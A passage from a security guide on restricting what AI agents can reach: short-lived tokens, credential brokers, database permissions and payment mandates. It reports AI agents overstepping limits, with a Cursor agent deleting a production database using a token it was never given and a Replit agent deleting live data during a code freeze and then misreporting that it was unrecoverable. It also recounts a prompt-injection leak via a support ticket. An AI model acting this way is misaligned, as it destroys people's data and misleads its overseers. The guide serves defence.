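    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::mugshop-reports/2026-11/*"
  }]
}
```

1. The application runs outside the agent's environment. It authenticates to STS and requests the reporting role with this policy for 15 minutes, the shortest time STS allows for a role.
2. STS checks that the application may use the role and returns temporary credentials.
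3. The application gives these credentials to the agent's environment.
4. A program that the agent runs uses them to sign a request for a November report. The storage service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, and returns the file.
5. If the program asks for October's report or tries to change November's, the storage service refuses.
6. After 15 minutes, the storage service refuses every request made with these credentials.

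A session policy can only take permissions away. If the application mistakenly listed the payroll files in the policy, the agent still couldn't read them, because the reporting role doesn't have access to them.

Most databases expect a username and password, so they need a different arrangement. A vault is a service that stores secrets, and some vaults, such as HashiCorp's, can also create a database login on demand. This is called a dynamic secret. An administrator gives the vault an account that may create logins, along with a template for them. When the application requests access for an agent at 10:00, the vault could run these commands, with a random password in place of the dots:

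```sql
CREATE ROLE "agent-7f3a" LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-05 10:05:00+00';
GRANT SELECT ON refunds TO "agent-7f3a";
```

The agent can now read the refunds table for five minutes, after which the vault removes the login. These commands are written for the PostgreSQL database, where the time limit applies only to new connections, so the vault must also revoke the login's permissions. Otherwise, a program that connected at 10:04 could keep reading. Each run gets its own username, so the database log also records which run read the table.

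Someone has to decide how much access each task needs, and Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes writing one template for each kind of task, such as reading three named tables and posting to one channel. The number of policies then depends on the number of kinds of task, not on how often the agents run. Each credential expires by the time its task ends. If the task takes longer than expected, the system can renew the credential, but only within the original permissions and up to a maximum duration.

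Silverlock would also bind each credential to its sender with a private key that the model never receives. But a DPoP proof doesn't cover a request's body, so the same proof would be valid for a refund of $18 or $50. Silverlock would therefore finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly that version.

The application still needs its own credential to request the agent's short-lived ones. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) analyzed malicious npm packages with names resembling those of real packages. Their code looked for AWS credentials and could use them to request further roles from STS. It also searched environment variables for HashiCorp Vault tokens. A thief who finds the application's credential doesn't need the agent's 15-minute one and can use the application's to obtain new ones, so the application's credential has to stay outside the agent's environment.

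### Adding the secret after the request leaves

With a token service, the agent still holds something a thief can use for a few minutes. A broker removes even that. Claude Code's web version, which runs the agent on Anthropic's servers, uses one for Git. Anthropic describes a proxy outside the sandbox that holds the real GitHub token. If the shop's coding agent has fixed a bug and wants to upload the change to the branch `fix-refund-total`, the request goes through these steps:

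1. The Git program in the sandbox contacts the proxy and presents its session credential, which doesn't contain the GitHub token.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the branch, and refuses the request if either is wrong.
3. The proxy attaches the GitHub token and sends the request to GitHub.
4. GitHub checks the token and stores the change. The reply returns to the sandbox without the token.

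A broker must read a request before it can add a credential to it. That is easy with Git because the program in the sandbox talks directly to the proxy. For other services, Anthropic describes two options. The shop can write a custom tool whose code runs outside the agent's environment and makes the authenticated request there, or it can send all the agent's web traffic through a decrypting proxy. The proxy works with any web service without a new tool for each, but the shop has to manage certificates and deal with programs that ignore proxy settings. A custom tool avoids both problems and can offer a single operation, such as refunding an order, so it is the better choice for a service the agent uses in only a few ways.

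The broker must attach each secret only to requests for the service it belongs to, which requires the same domain checks as an egress proxy. It should also examine replies, because some services have diagnostic pages that repeat a request's headers and would send the secret back to the agent. The broker can block those pages or remove the secret from the reply.

### What the agent can still do through a broker

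An agent can't leak a secret it never had, even if malicious text persuades it to try. In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, the agent would have found no cloud credentials to send if a broker had held them.

But the broker carries out any request that passes its checks. The table compares three ways to give a coding agent access to GitHub when hostile text influences what it does. In this comparison, the long-lived key and the short-lived token both cover all branches.

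| What the hostile text tries to achieve | Long-lived key in the environment | 15-minute token in the environment | Broker that checks the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets a usable credential | Possible | Possible, for up to 15 minutes | Not possible through the agent |
| The agent changes another branch | Possible | Possible while the token lasts | Refused |
| The agent puts harmful code on the permitted branch | Possible | Possible while the token lasts | Possible |

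In the last row, the broker makes no difference because uploading code to that branch is the agent's job, so somebody has to review the code before the shop uses it. Similarly, a broker for the payment company keeps the payment key safe but will add it to a refund request for the wrong order, unless it also applies the shop's rule on refunds.

Silverlock suggests reducing what an agent can do as a task goes on. If the agent asks for customer records, the system closes the agent's connections to outside addresses for the rest of the task before releasing the records. This limits leaks of the data itself, which hiding the key from the model doesn't, but it also blocks harmless work, such as looking up a courier's website after reading a customer's address.

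A broker also puts many secrets in one place. Anthropic's guide lists LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, among the programs that can add credentials to requests. Amazon found that attackers' agents spent about a month, starting October 3, 2026, searching for LiteLLM and similar programs exposed to the internet. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents extracted API keys, tested them and used them to pay for further searches. Amazon cautions that the attackers didn't necessarily breach every target in the agents' records. A broker that only the shop's agents can reach wouldn't appear in such a search.

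### A five-minute token and a 90-day key

Suppose the shop has 200,000 customer records and an agent accidentally publishes a credential that can read them. In one case the credential is a token that lasts five minutes, in the other a key that lasts 90 days, and the shop issued it just before the leak. The time a thief has is

usable time = max(0, min(expiry, revocation) − start)

Here expiry, revocation and the thief's start are all in minutes after the leak. If the thief copies 1,000 records a minute, the losses are as follows:

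| What happens | Five-minute token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Thief starts after 1 minute, staff revoke after 60 | 4 minutes, 4,000 records | 59 minutes, 59,000 records |
| Thief starts after 1 minute, nobody notices | 4 minutes, 4,000 records | Almost 90 days, all 200,000 records |
| Thief starts after 10 minutes, staff revoke after 60 | Nothing | 50 minutes, 50,000 records |
| Thief controls the agent's environment from minute 1 and gets each new token until staff shut it down after 60 | 59 minutes, 59,000 records | 59 minutes, 59,000 records |

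The short-lived token helps most when nobody notices the leak. It makes no difference in the last row, because the thief receives each new token when the agent does. It also wouldn't help much if the shop had only 4,000 customers, because the thief could copy every record before the token expired. A program can copy many records in four minutes, so the shop should also limit which ones the token can reach.

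Many keys last far longer than 90 days. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* describes a credential that the UK's Planning Inspectorate had left on GitHub for 18 months. It gave read and write access to the agency's entire Microsoft 365 system, far more than the original job required. The agency says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the researcher's report and that nobody had stolen data.

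Short lifetimes also have a drawback, because a token can expire while an agent still needs it. One network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major outage that began when an agent kept using an expired credential. The company took a long time to find the cause because it kept almost no logs for non-human accounts. An application that uses five-minute tokens has to renew them reliably and report clearly when a renewal fails.

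### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot for sales teams, owned by Salesloft. Companies connected it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift received OAuth tokens for those connections. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen the tokens.

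Most of the data theft followed between August 8 and 18. More than 700 organizations may have been affected, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hackers steal data from Salesforce instances in widespread campaign* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the thieves exported large amounts of data and looked in particular for keys to AWS and to Snowflake, a data storage service. The tokens were valid, so the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce itself.

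Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20, according to the copy of Google's account in OffSeq's *OSINT*. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), at first covered the connection to Salesforce. On August 28, Google found that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

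The thieves took the tokens from Salesloft, which held them for hundreds of companies, much as a broker does. They did not need to trick the chatbot, so keeping the tokens out of its context would not have prevented the theft. Narrower scopes would have reduced what each token could export, and sender binding could have made the stolen copies useless.

### METR's model key, March 2026

A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran agents on a personal cloud machine with an API key for METR's account at a model developer. The agents were behind a Google login, but a bug in the researcher's AI-written application silently turned it off, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the agents.

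METR (2026) reports that an attacker found the site and asked an agent for its API key. The attacker also set up permanent access to the machine. Over three weeks, the stolen key was used for about $600,000 worth of model use, charged to credits that the developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for publicly available models, and METR believes that the attacker obtained no sensitive information.

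METR often uses models heavily, so the extra use didn't stand out, and staff were used to seeing odd error messages. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill drew attention to the extra use, and it couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can, started monitoring keys for unusual use and made its credentials expire sooner.

With a broker, the agent would have had no key to reveal. The attacker could still have used the broker from the researcher's machine, so the thefts might have continued, but only until METR shut the machine down. With the key itself, the attacker could work from anywhere until METR replaced it.

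### A leaked secret on GitHub, November 2026

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) describes attackers who used agents to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to sign in through OAuth. The agents then signed in as those applications and explored the organizations that owned them.

In one case, an agent found such a secret, signed in and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for secrets, five minutes after starting its search. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes come from a single case and aren't an average. They also run from the start of the search, so they don't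 show how long the secret had been public. Many reports link the case to ARTEX, an open-source program for testing and attacking systems, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

The organization had put other secrets in a vault, which is good practice, but one application's leaked secret was enough to open it. Microsoft recommends managed identities where a service supports them. The cloud platform then confirms the application's identity, so developers have no secret to store in their code.

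Deleting a leaked secret from the code still leaves it in the Git history. GitGuardian tested this by hiding nine credentials in a simulated repository and asking ARTEX to examine it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including one that the researchers had deleted in the commit after they added it. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test covered only the search.

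Microsoft and GitGuardian therefore advise revoking or replacing any secret exposed in public code without waiting for signs of abuse, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports. GitGuardian adds that staff first need to know which applications depend on the secret, because replacing it may otherwise cause an outage. While the shop worked that out after a leak, the thief could use the key. If the shop already had a list of its keys and the programs that use them, it could replace the leaked key within minutes.

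## Database and cloud permissions

The vault's five-minute login could read every row of the refunds table, including rows about customers unrelated to the agent's task. A shorter lifetime wouldn't have narrowed that access, but most databases let an administrator restrict a login by operation, table, column and row. The database enforces these limits regardless of which program sends the request or what text led the model to make it.

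### Roles, columns, views and stored procedures

In PostgreSQL, a role is an account with its own permissions. A new role can't read any of the shop's tables until someone grants it access, so the permissions work as an allowlist. The shop can combine several kinds of limit:

| Mechanism | What it does | Use at the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Allows reading but no changes | An agent that summarizes refunds | Everything in the tables it may read |
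| Column permissions | Allow only named columns of a table | Show an order's item and price but not its card details | Those columns in every row |
| Row-level security | Allows only rows that meet a condition | Show one customer's orders | Roles that are exempt from the condition |
| View | Saves a query that programs can read like a table | Show refund totals per product without names | Whatever the saved query includes by mistake |
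| Stored procedure | Runs fixed code inside the database | Record a refund within the $50 limit | Errors in that code |

A PostgreSQL view normally reads the underlying tables with its owner's permissions, so the shop can show an agent refund totals without giving it access to the refunds table. But if an administrator creates a view of the orders table, an agent that reads the view may see every customer's orders, even if a row-level rule hides them in the table itself. The shop can set the view to use the reader's permissions instead.

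A stored procedure can also run with its owner's permissions, which makes it a protected subsystem in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The support agent's role then only needs permission to call `reserve_refund(1182, 18.00)`, not to write to the refunds table. The procedure locks the order, checks the limit and records the refund in one transaction, because the shop's refund rule requires an indivisible step. However, PostgreSQL lets every role call a new procedure unless the owner withdraws that permission, so a role that looks read-only may still be able to change data.

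### A row-level rule for the refund agent

The support agent should see only the orders of the customer it is talking to. The shop could write this rule:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, item, total) ON orders TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer')::int);
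```

When customer 204 signs in, the application sets `shop.customer` to 204. PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every query that the agent's role makes on the table, including one with no conditions of its own:

```sql
SELECT id, item, total FROM orders;
```

If the table contains three orders, the results are as follows:

| Order | Customer | Item | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
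| 1128 | 377 | teapot | returned | hidden |
| 1182 | 204 | mug | returned | returned |
| 1190 | 512 | bowl | returned | hidden |

If the model requests order 1128 by mistake, the database returns no rows and no error. The agent might then tell the customer that the order doesn't exist, so the order tool should return a message saying that this customer has no order with that number. If the application doesn't set a customer, the query fails.

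Any program that can run its own SQL (the language of database queries) can also change `shop.customer`, so the rule is reliable only if the agent uses an order tool with a fixed query and the tool's code takes the customer from the sign-in. If the agent has to write its own queries, the shop can give each conversation a separate login and keep a protected table that links logins to customers. The rule can then look up the customer from the login, which the agent can't change.

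Filtering can also leak protected information through the number of rows it leaves, as Millstone and colleagues found in one of their trials.

### Why a service key cancels the rule

PostgreSQL doesn't apply row-level rules to superusers or to roles with a special exemption, and normally not to a table's owner either. These exemptions are useful because a backup program has to copy every row, and a program that calculates the month's sales needs every customer's orders.

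A service key is a credential for such a powerful role, intended for an application's own servers. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, calls the role `service_role`. If the support agent connected with a service key, the query above would return all three orders, because the database wouldn't apply the rule to that role even though the rule was switched on. Adding more rules of the same kind wouldn't help, so the shop would have to connect the agent with a different role.

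On cloud platforms, an administrator account can give an agent more access than it needs. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends a separate service account for each agent, with only the roles it needs. For Google's AlloyDB database, that might be the viewer role instead of the administrator role.

Some database products don't offer credentials with narrower permissions. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) explains that anyone with a connection string for the Prisma Postgres service can read and write the whole database, because the credential can't be limited to certain tables or made read-only. With such a database, the shop would have to keep the credential in a tool and enforce its rules there.

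### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an agent with a service key could leak data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario. A developer connects Cursor, a code editor with an agent, to a database through Supabase's MCP server. The agent has the `service_role` role. The developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets.

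An attacker files a support ticket containing hostile instructions. The agent follows them, reads a private table of tokens for other services, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker can then read that message on the support page, without any database access beyond the ability to file a ticket.

Removing the agent's write permission would have prevented this leak. The agent needed only read access to list tickets, and Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only configuration limited to one project. But Willison sees enormous risk even in a read-only connection. The tokens could still enter the model's context, and the agent could then send them out through another tool, such as one that sends email.

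A support agent that replies to tickets needs write access to them, so it can't be read-only. The shop should withhold permission to read the token table, since the agent doesn't need it to answer questions about broken mugs.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responded in September. The company had received no reports of a customer losing data this way, and it noted that the problem affects any database connected to an agent. It also said that its MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security. That is correct in that the database enforced its rules as designed, but in the demonstration those rules exempted the agent's role.

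Supabase had tried wrapping query results in instructions not to follow any commands inside them. It had tested these instructions on weaker models and had also tried classifiers to detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase's main advice was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data," meaning data in the live system that customers use. It recommended connecting agents to a development database, a separate branch or anonymized data instead, and also recommended manual approval and logging. It planned to add access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data.

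This is good advice for coding agents, though Supabase conceded that many people who build software by describing it to an AI have only one database. The advice doesn't work for the shop's support agent, which can't answer a question about order 1182 from a database of invented orders. An agent that has to use live data needs the narrow role and the row-level rule.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

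PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud platform. On April 24, 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The company's founder described the deletion in a long post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and Railway published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

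1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
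4. It sent a single deletion request. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. The volume contained the production database.
5. The volume's backups also disappeared from view. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and its customers spent Saturday without recent bookings while Crane helped them reconstruct the data from payment records, calendars and emails.
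6. Railway recovered the database, and Crane announced this on April 27.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This answer fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generates such answers afterward from the text of the conversation.

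### Where the accounts differ

Crane describes a task in staging, while Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Both accounts can be true in a sense, because the task concerned staging but the token also worked in production.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been restricted. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that PocketOS had no warning that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that the token had the widest of several available scopes, but concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the choice obvious.

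Railway's *Public API* lists account tokens, workspace tokens and project tokens, and says that project tokens work in only one environment. It also lists OAuth tokens for outside applications, with permissions that the user approves. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens can't be limited by environment. Crane seems to be right that they can't be limited by operation, at least for account, workspace and project tokens, since the documentation describes no way to restrict these to managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a project token for production, and that token could probably have deleted the production volume too.

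Crane says the backups were in the same volume and were lost with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. This made no practical difference to PocketOS at first, because it could not restore the backups itself and still had no answer from Railway after 30 hours.

Reporters also disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine writes that the company could not fully recover the data from the past few months. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab's account and Crane's announcement support the Tom's Hardware report. Techzine's version matches the situation before the recovery.

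### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it, but the API had no such delay. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned in mid-April that a deletion was permanent. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about another customer who lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee confirms that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The gap was therefore known, and an agent was more likely than a person to use the API.

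Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups and will review how it presents the different tokens.

Railway's progress on backups is harder to judge. In a forum thread (document8n, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*), a Railway employee wrote that the company was separating backups from volumes so that deleting one couldn't remove the other. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still listed "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" as a limitation. Railway has since introduced access groups, which limit which projects team members can see, but according to its documentation, they don't change what a workspace token can reach.

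### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with the agent from Replit, a platform for creating and running software. The agent then deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, this erased 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the instruction existed only as text in the conversation. The agent also claimed that the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it.

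Replit applications used a single database for development and for live data, so the agent could reach live data with its ordinary access and did not have to find a token. Lemkin had assumed that the development and live databases were separate. PocketOS did have a staging environment, but its agent could reach a credential that worked outside it.

Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically and restricting the agent to the development one by default. It also improved its tools for restoring data, gave the agent access to documentation on them, and announced a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's *Production Databases* now describes dedicated databases for live data, and another documentation page suggests asking the agent to run a read-only query on production. Read-only access prevents another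 deletion by that route, but the agent can still read live data, so a leak of the kind that General Analysis demonstrated remains possible.

### Four missing permissions

The three cases call for different remedies:

| Remedy | Supabase demonstration | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for staging and production | Prevents the leak if the test database contains no real secrets | Prevents the deletion if the agent can't find the production credential | Prevents the deletion |
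| Credential limited by operation | Read-only access closes the route | A token for domains only prevents the deletion | Little help, because developers often need to delete test data |
| Delayed deletion | No effect | Makes the deletion easy to undo | Helps only if it covers records inside the database |
| Backups the credential can't reach | No effect | Speed up the recovery | Help if someone deletes the backups too |

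Separate staging and production environments are the best starting point for a coding agent, because they let it break things in staging without affecting production. The credentials need to be separate too. If the production token is in the project folder, an agent working in staging can read it and use it to access production.

Limiting the operations a credential allows is the better protection when the credential has to work in production. An agent with a domain token that can't delete storage could still take the shop's website offline by removing its domain, but it couldn't use the token to delete the order records.

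Delayed deletion protects data even when the credential is too broad and the agent is wrong. That protection depends on preventing the agent from shortening the delay first. Railway's delay is fixed at 48 hours. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer complained in August that every attempt to delete a volume reported success while the volume remained visible. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was waiting out this delay and that nobody could shorten it. An agent in the same situation might look for another way to delete the volume, so the API's reply should make clear that the deletion is scheduled.

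The 48-hour delay also applies only to deleting the volume, so an agent with a database login can delete every order without triggering it. To recover the orders, the shop needs a copy of the data from before the deletion. Railway's guide to PostgreSQL backups recommends combining volume backups, point-in-time recovery (which restores the database as it was at a chosen moment) and exported copies that the customer controls.

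At least one backup of the database should be beyond the reach of the agent's credential. Railway's API guide from April lists an operation for deleting backups, so an agent with a full-access token could delete both the data and its backups. A Railway employee in document8n's thread recommends an off-site copy, because storage inside a project can be lost with the project. A shop could have a separate program write a copy to another cloud account every night, using a credential that can add copies but not change or delete them. If the last copy is from 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the shop loses at most 13 hours of orders.

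### Was the agent or the user at fault?

The agent in the PocketOS case behaved badly. It used a credential that nobody had given it for the task and deleted storage without being asked or checking what was on it. Crane reports that the agent had instructions to avoid destructive actions, both from Cursor and in the project's own rules. Lemkin's agent had even clearer instructions. If the agent's conduct is the problem, the remedy is a model that follows its instructions and asks when it is unsure.

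In July 2026, three months after the PocketOS deletion, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake. It confused a developer's production database with a test one and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data. These cases show that a leading model with unrestricted rights can still destroy a live database, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody reports the agents that had the same access and caused no harm.

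Other people blame PocketOS for where it kept the token. In the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one commenter says customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. This criticism is fair, since the agent could not have deleted the volume through the API without the token. Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token there if it had known what the token could do.

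Storing keys carefully only partly solves the problem. On October 21, 2026, Railway disclosed that an intruder may have read customers' environment variables. According to Datta, Railway then invalidated all API and project tokens created before the incident. A customer who had moved a key from a stray file into Railway's settings could still have had it exposed. In the Supabase and Replit cases, the agents were using access that people had given them, not misplaced tokens.

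In Railway's account, Abdelwahab also puts some of the blame on the agent's use of an old part of the API, which skipped the platform's safeguards. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, claiming that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But an agent that also has a shell and a token on disk can still call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

How to divide the blame matters for contracts and compensation, and Crane has contacted lawyers, but it matters less for deciding what to fix. Better token storage would have protected only PocketOS. A delay in the API protects every customer, including those who store their tokens badly and those whose agents misread a task. Railway added the delay within a week of the deletion.

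## Payment credentials and spending limits

A card number, like the Railway token in the PocketOS case, allows far more than one task needs. Suppose the shop's manager wants an agent to buy a label printer and gives it the number, expiry date and security code of the company card. The agent can now pay almost any online shop, repeatedly, up to the credit limit. Anyone who copies those details from the conversation can do the same until the card expires or the manager cancels it.

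A payment token is a substitute for the card number. The card network or a payment company keeps the link to the real card, and it can attach conditions that it checks whenever a shop presents the token.

| | Card number | Payment token for the printer |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Almost any shop that takes cards | PackRight, an office supplier |
| Amount | Up to the credit limit | Up to $200 |
| Time | Often years | One hour |
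| What a thief can do with a copy | Buy goods anywhere | At most, pay PackRight $200 within the hour |

Not every payment token has all three limits. Phone wallet tokens hide the card number from shops, but they typically work wherever the owner taps the phone. A token for an agent needs the limits as well as a hidden card number, because the agent may misuse a card without ever seeing its number.

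### A purchase with the user present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol from Google that adds signed documents, called mandates, to a payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers how much the user pays, to whom and with which card. If the agent finds a suitable printer at PackRight for $180 while the manager is at the computer, the purchase goes like this:

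1. The agent fills a cart. PackRight signs a checkout document listing one printer at $180, which commits it to those terms.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls.
3. The trusted surface shows the manager the purchase, asks for a fingerprint or similar check, and signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it, sometimes together with the card network, and returns a payment token.
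5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to PackRight, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. PackRight's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and PackRight then issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same fingerprint of PackRight's document:

h = SHA-256(signed checkout)

If someone steals the payment mandate and attaches it to a different $180 cart, the fingerprints don't match and the payment fails.

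The fingerprint also lets the parties link the two mandates without sharing everything in them. PackRight sees the items. The credential provider and the card network see the payee, amount, card and fingerprint, but AP2 does not send them the item list.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires that the trusted surface work without a language model and that ordinary code carry out every check. A language model may draft the mandates but may not approve them.

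"Signed by the user" can describe different arrangements. The manager's own device or wallet may hold the signing key, or the company that provides the agent may hold it and sign after getting the manager's consent on screen. In the second case, the signature shows only that the company reports the consent, so everyone who relies on it has to trust the company. The company must also keep the key where the agent can't use it.

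Much of this procedure is optional when the manager is present. According to AP2, an ordinary checkout page, where the buyer deals directly with the merchant, can often replace all of it.

### A purchase while the user is away

Mandates matter more when the manager wants the agent to buy the printer overnight if the price drops. There is no final cart to approve yet, so the manager signs open mandates, which state limits instead of a particular purchase. A shortened payment mandate might look like this:

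```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "packright", "name": "PackRight" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxb..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "x": "QpSyxP...", "y": "37HLd7..." } },
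  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

The maximum is in cents, so the limit is $200. The `reference` links this mandate to an open checkout mandate that lists the acceptable printers, and `cnf` contains the agent's public key. The mandate expires at 11:00 UTC on December 5, 2026. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish the task.

When the price drops, the agent gets a signed checkout from PackRight and signs closed mandates for that exact purchase with its own key. It presents them together with the manager's open ones. Each party checks both signatures and compares the purchase with the limits that concern it. Suppose that the manager has allowed one printer, either model A or model B:

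| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| Model A from PackRight for $180 | Allowed |
| Model A from PackRight for $220 | The credential provider refuses, because the amount is too high |
| Model A from another shop for $180 | The credential provider refuses, because the payee isn't on the list |
| Ink from PackRight for $180 | PackRight has to refuse, because ink isn't on the list |
| Two discounted model A printers from PackRight for $90 each | PackRight has to refuse, because the quantity is one |

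In the last two rows, the protection depends on the merchant, which may prefer to make the sale. The credential provider can't help because it doesn't receive the list of items. If PackRight skipped the check, the mandate would at least give the manager clear evidence in a dispute.

A party that doesn't recognize one of the limits must treat that limit as failed. The party can then ask the manager to approve the final purchase directly. The agent reveals only the parts of a mandate that a check requires. If the manager had approved three suppliers, PackRight would not learn the names of the other two.

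### Versions and adoption

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies. According to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, the first version used an "intent mandate" for the user's request and a "cart mandate" for the exact purchase. When Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, it released version 0.2, which added the procedure for absent users. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported the donation in April and noted that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group responsible for it. AP2's documentation describes version 0.2, but details may change because the FIDO Alliance plans to develop the protocol further.

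The largest deployment so far is probably Google's own. On November 17, 2026, Google opened the task mode of its Gemini app to free users in six countries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that additional features, starting in the US, include paying through AP2 with tokenized Visa and Mastercard cards. The app has more than a billion monthly users, but that figure doesn't show how many let Gemini pay for anything.

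Other shops can use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for shopping through agents. In the August 25, 2026 version of UCP, AP2 is an extension that works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it, so a shop can adopt UCP without adopting AP2. For example, Google's direct checkout in Canada runs on UCP. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (2026) describes customers paying with details saved in Google Wallet but doesn't mention mandates.

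### AP2's own threat analysis

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and its threat analysis treats every agent as a possible attacker. Hostile text on a web page may still lead the agent to choose a bad printer. The analysis allows for this and relies on the limits to cap the loss, here at $200.

The protection against spending one mandate twice is weaker. The agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. But the agent is the suspected attacker, so this rule protects the manager only if ordinary code holds the agent's key and enforces the rule. The documentation suggests this design as one option, but elsewhere it assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which hostile text can influence. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't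 require them to.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, but gives `100.50` as an example. The total budget for repeated payments has no stated unit, and its example is `1000.00`. If one company writes a $200 limit as 20000 cents and another reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000, and every signature would still be valid. A shop that builds on version 0.2 should test its limits with real amounts before relying on them.

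### What a signed mandate proves

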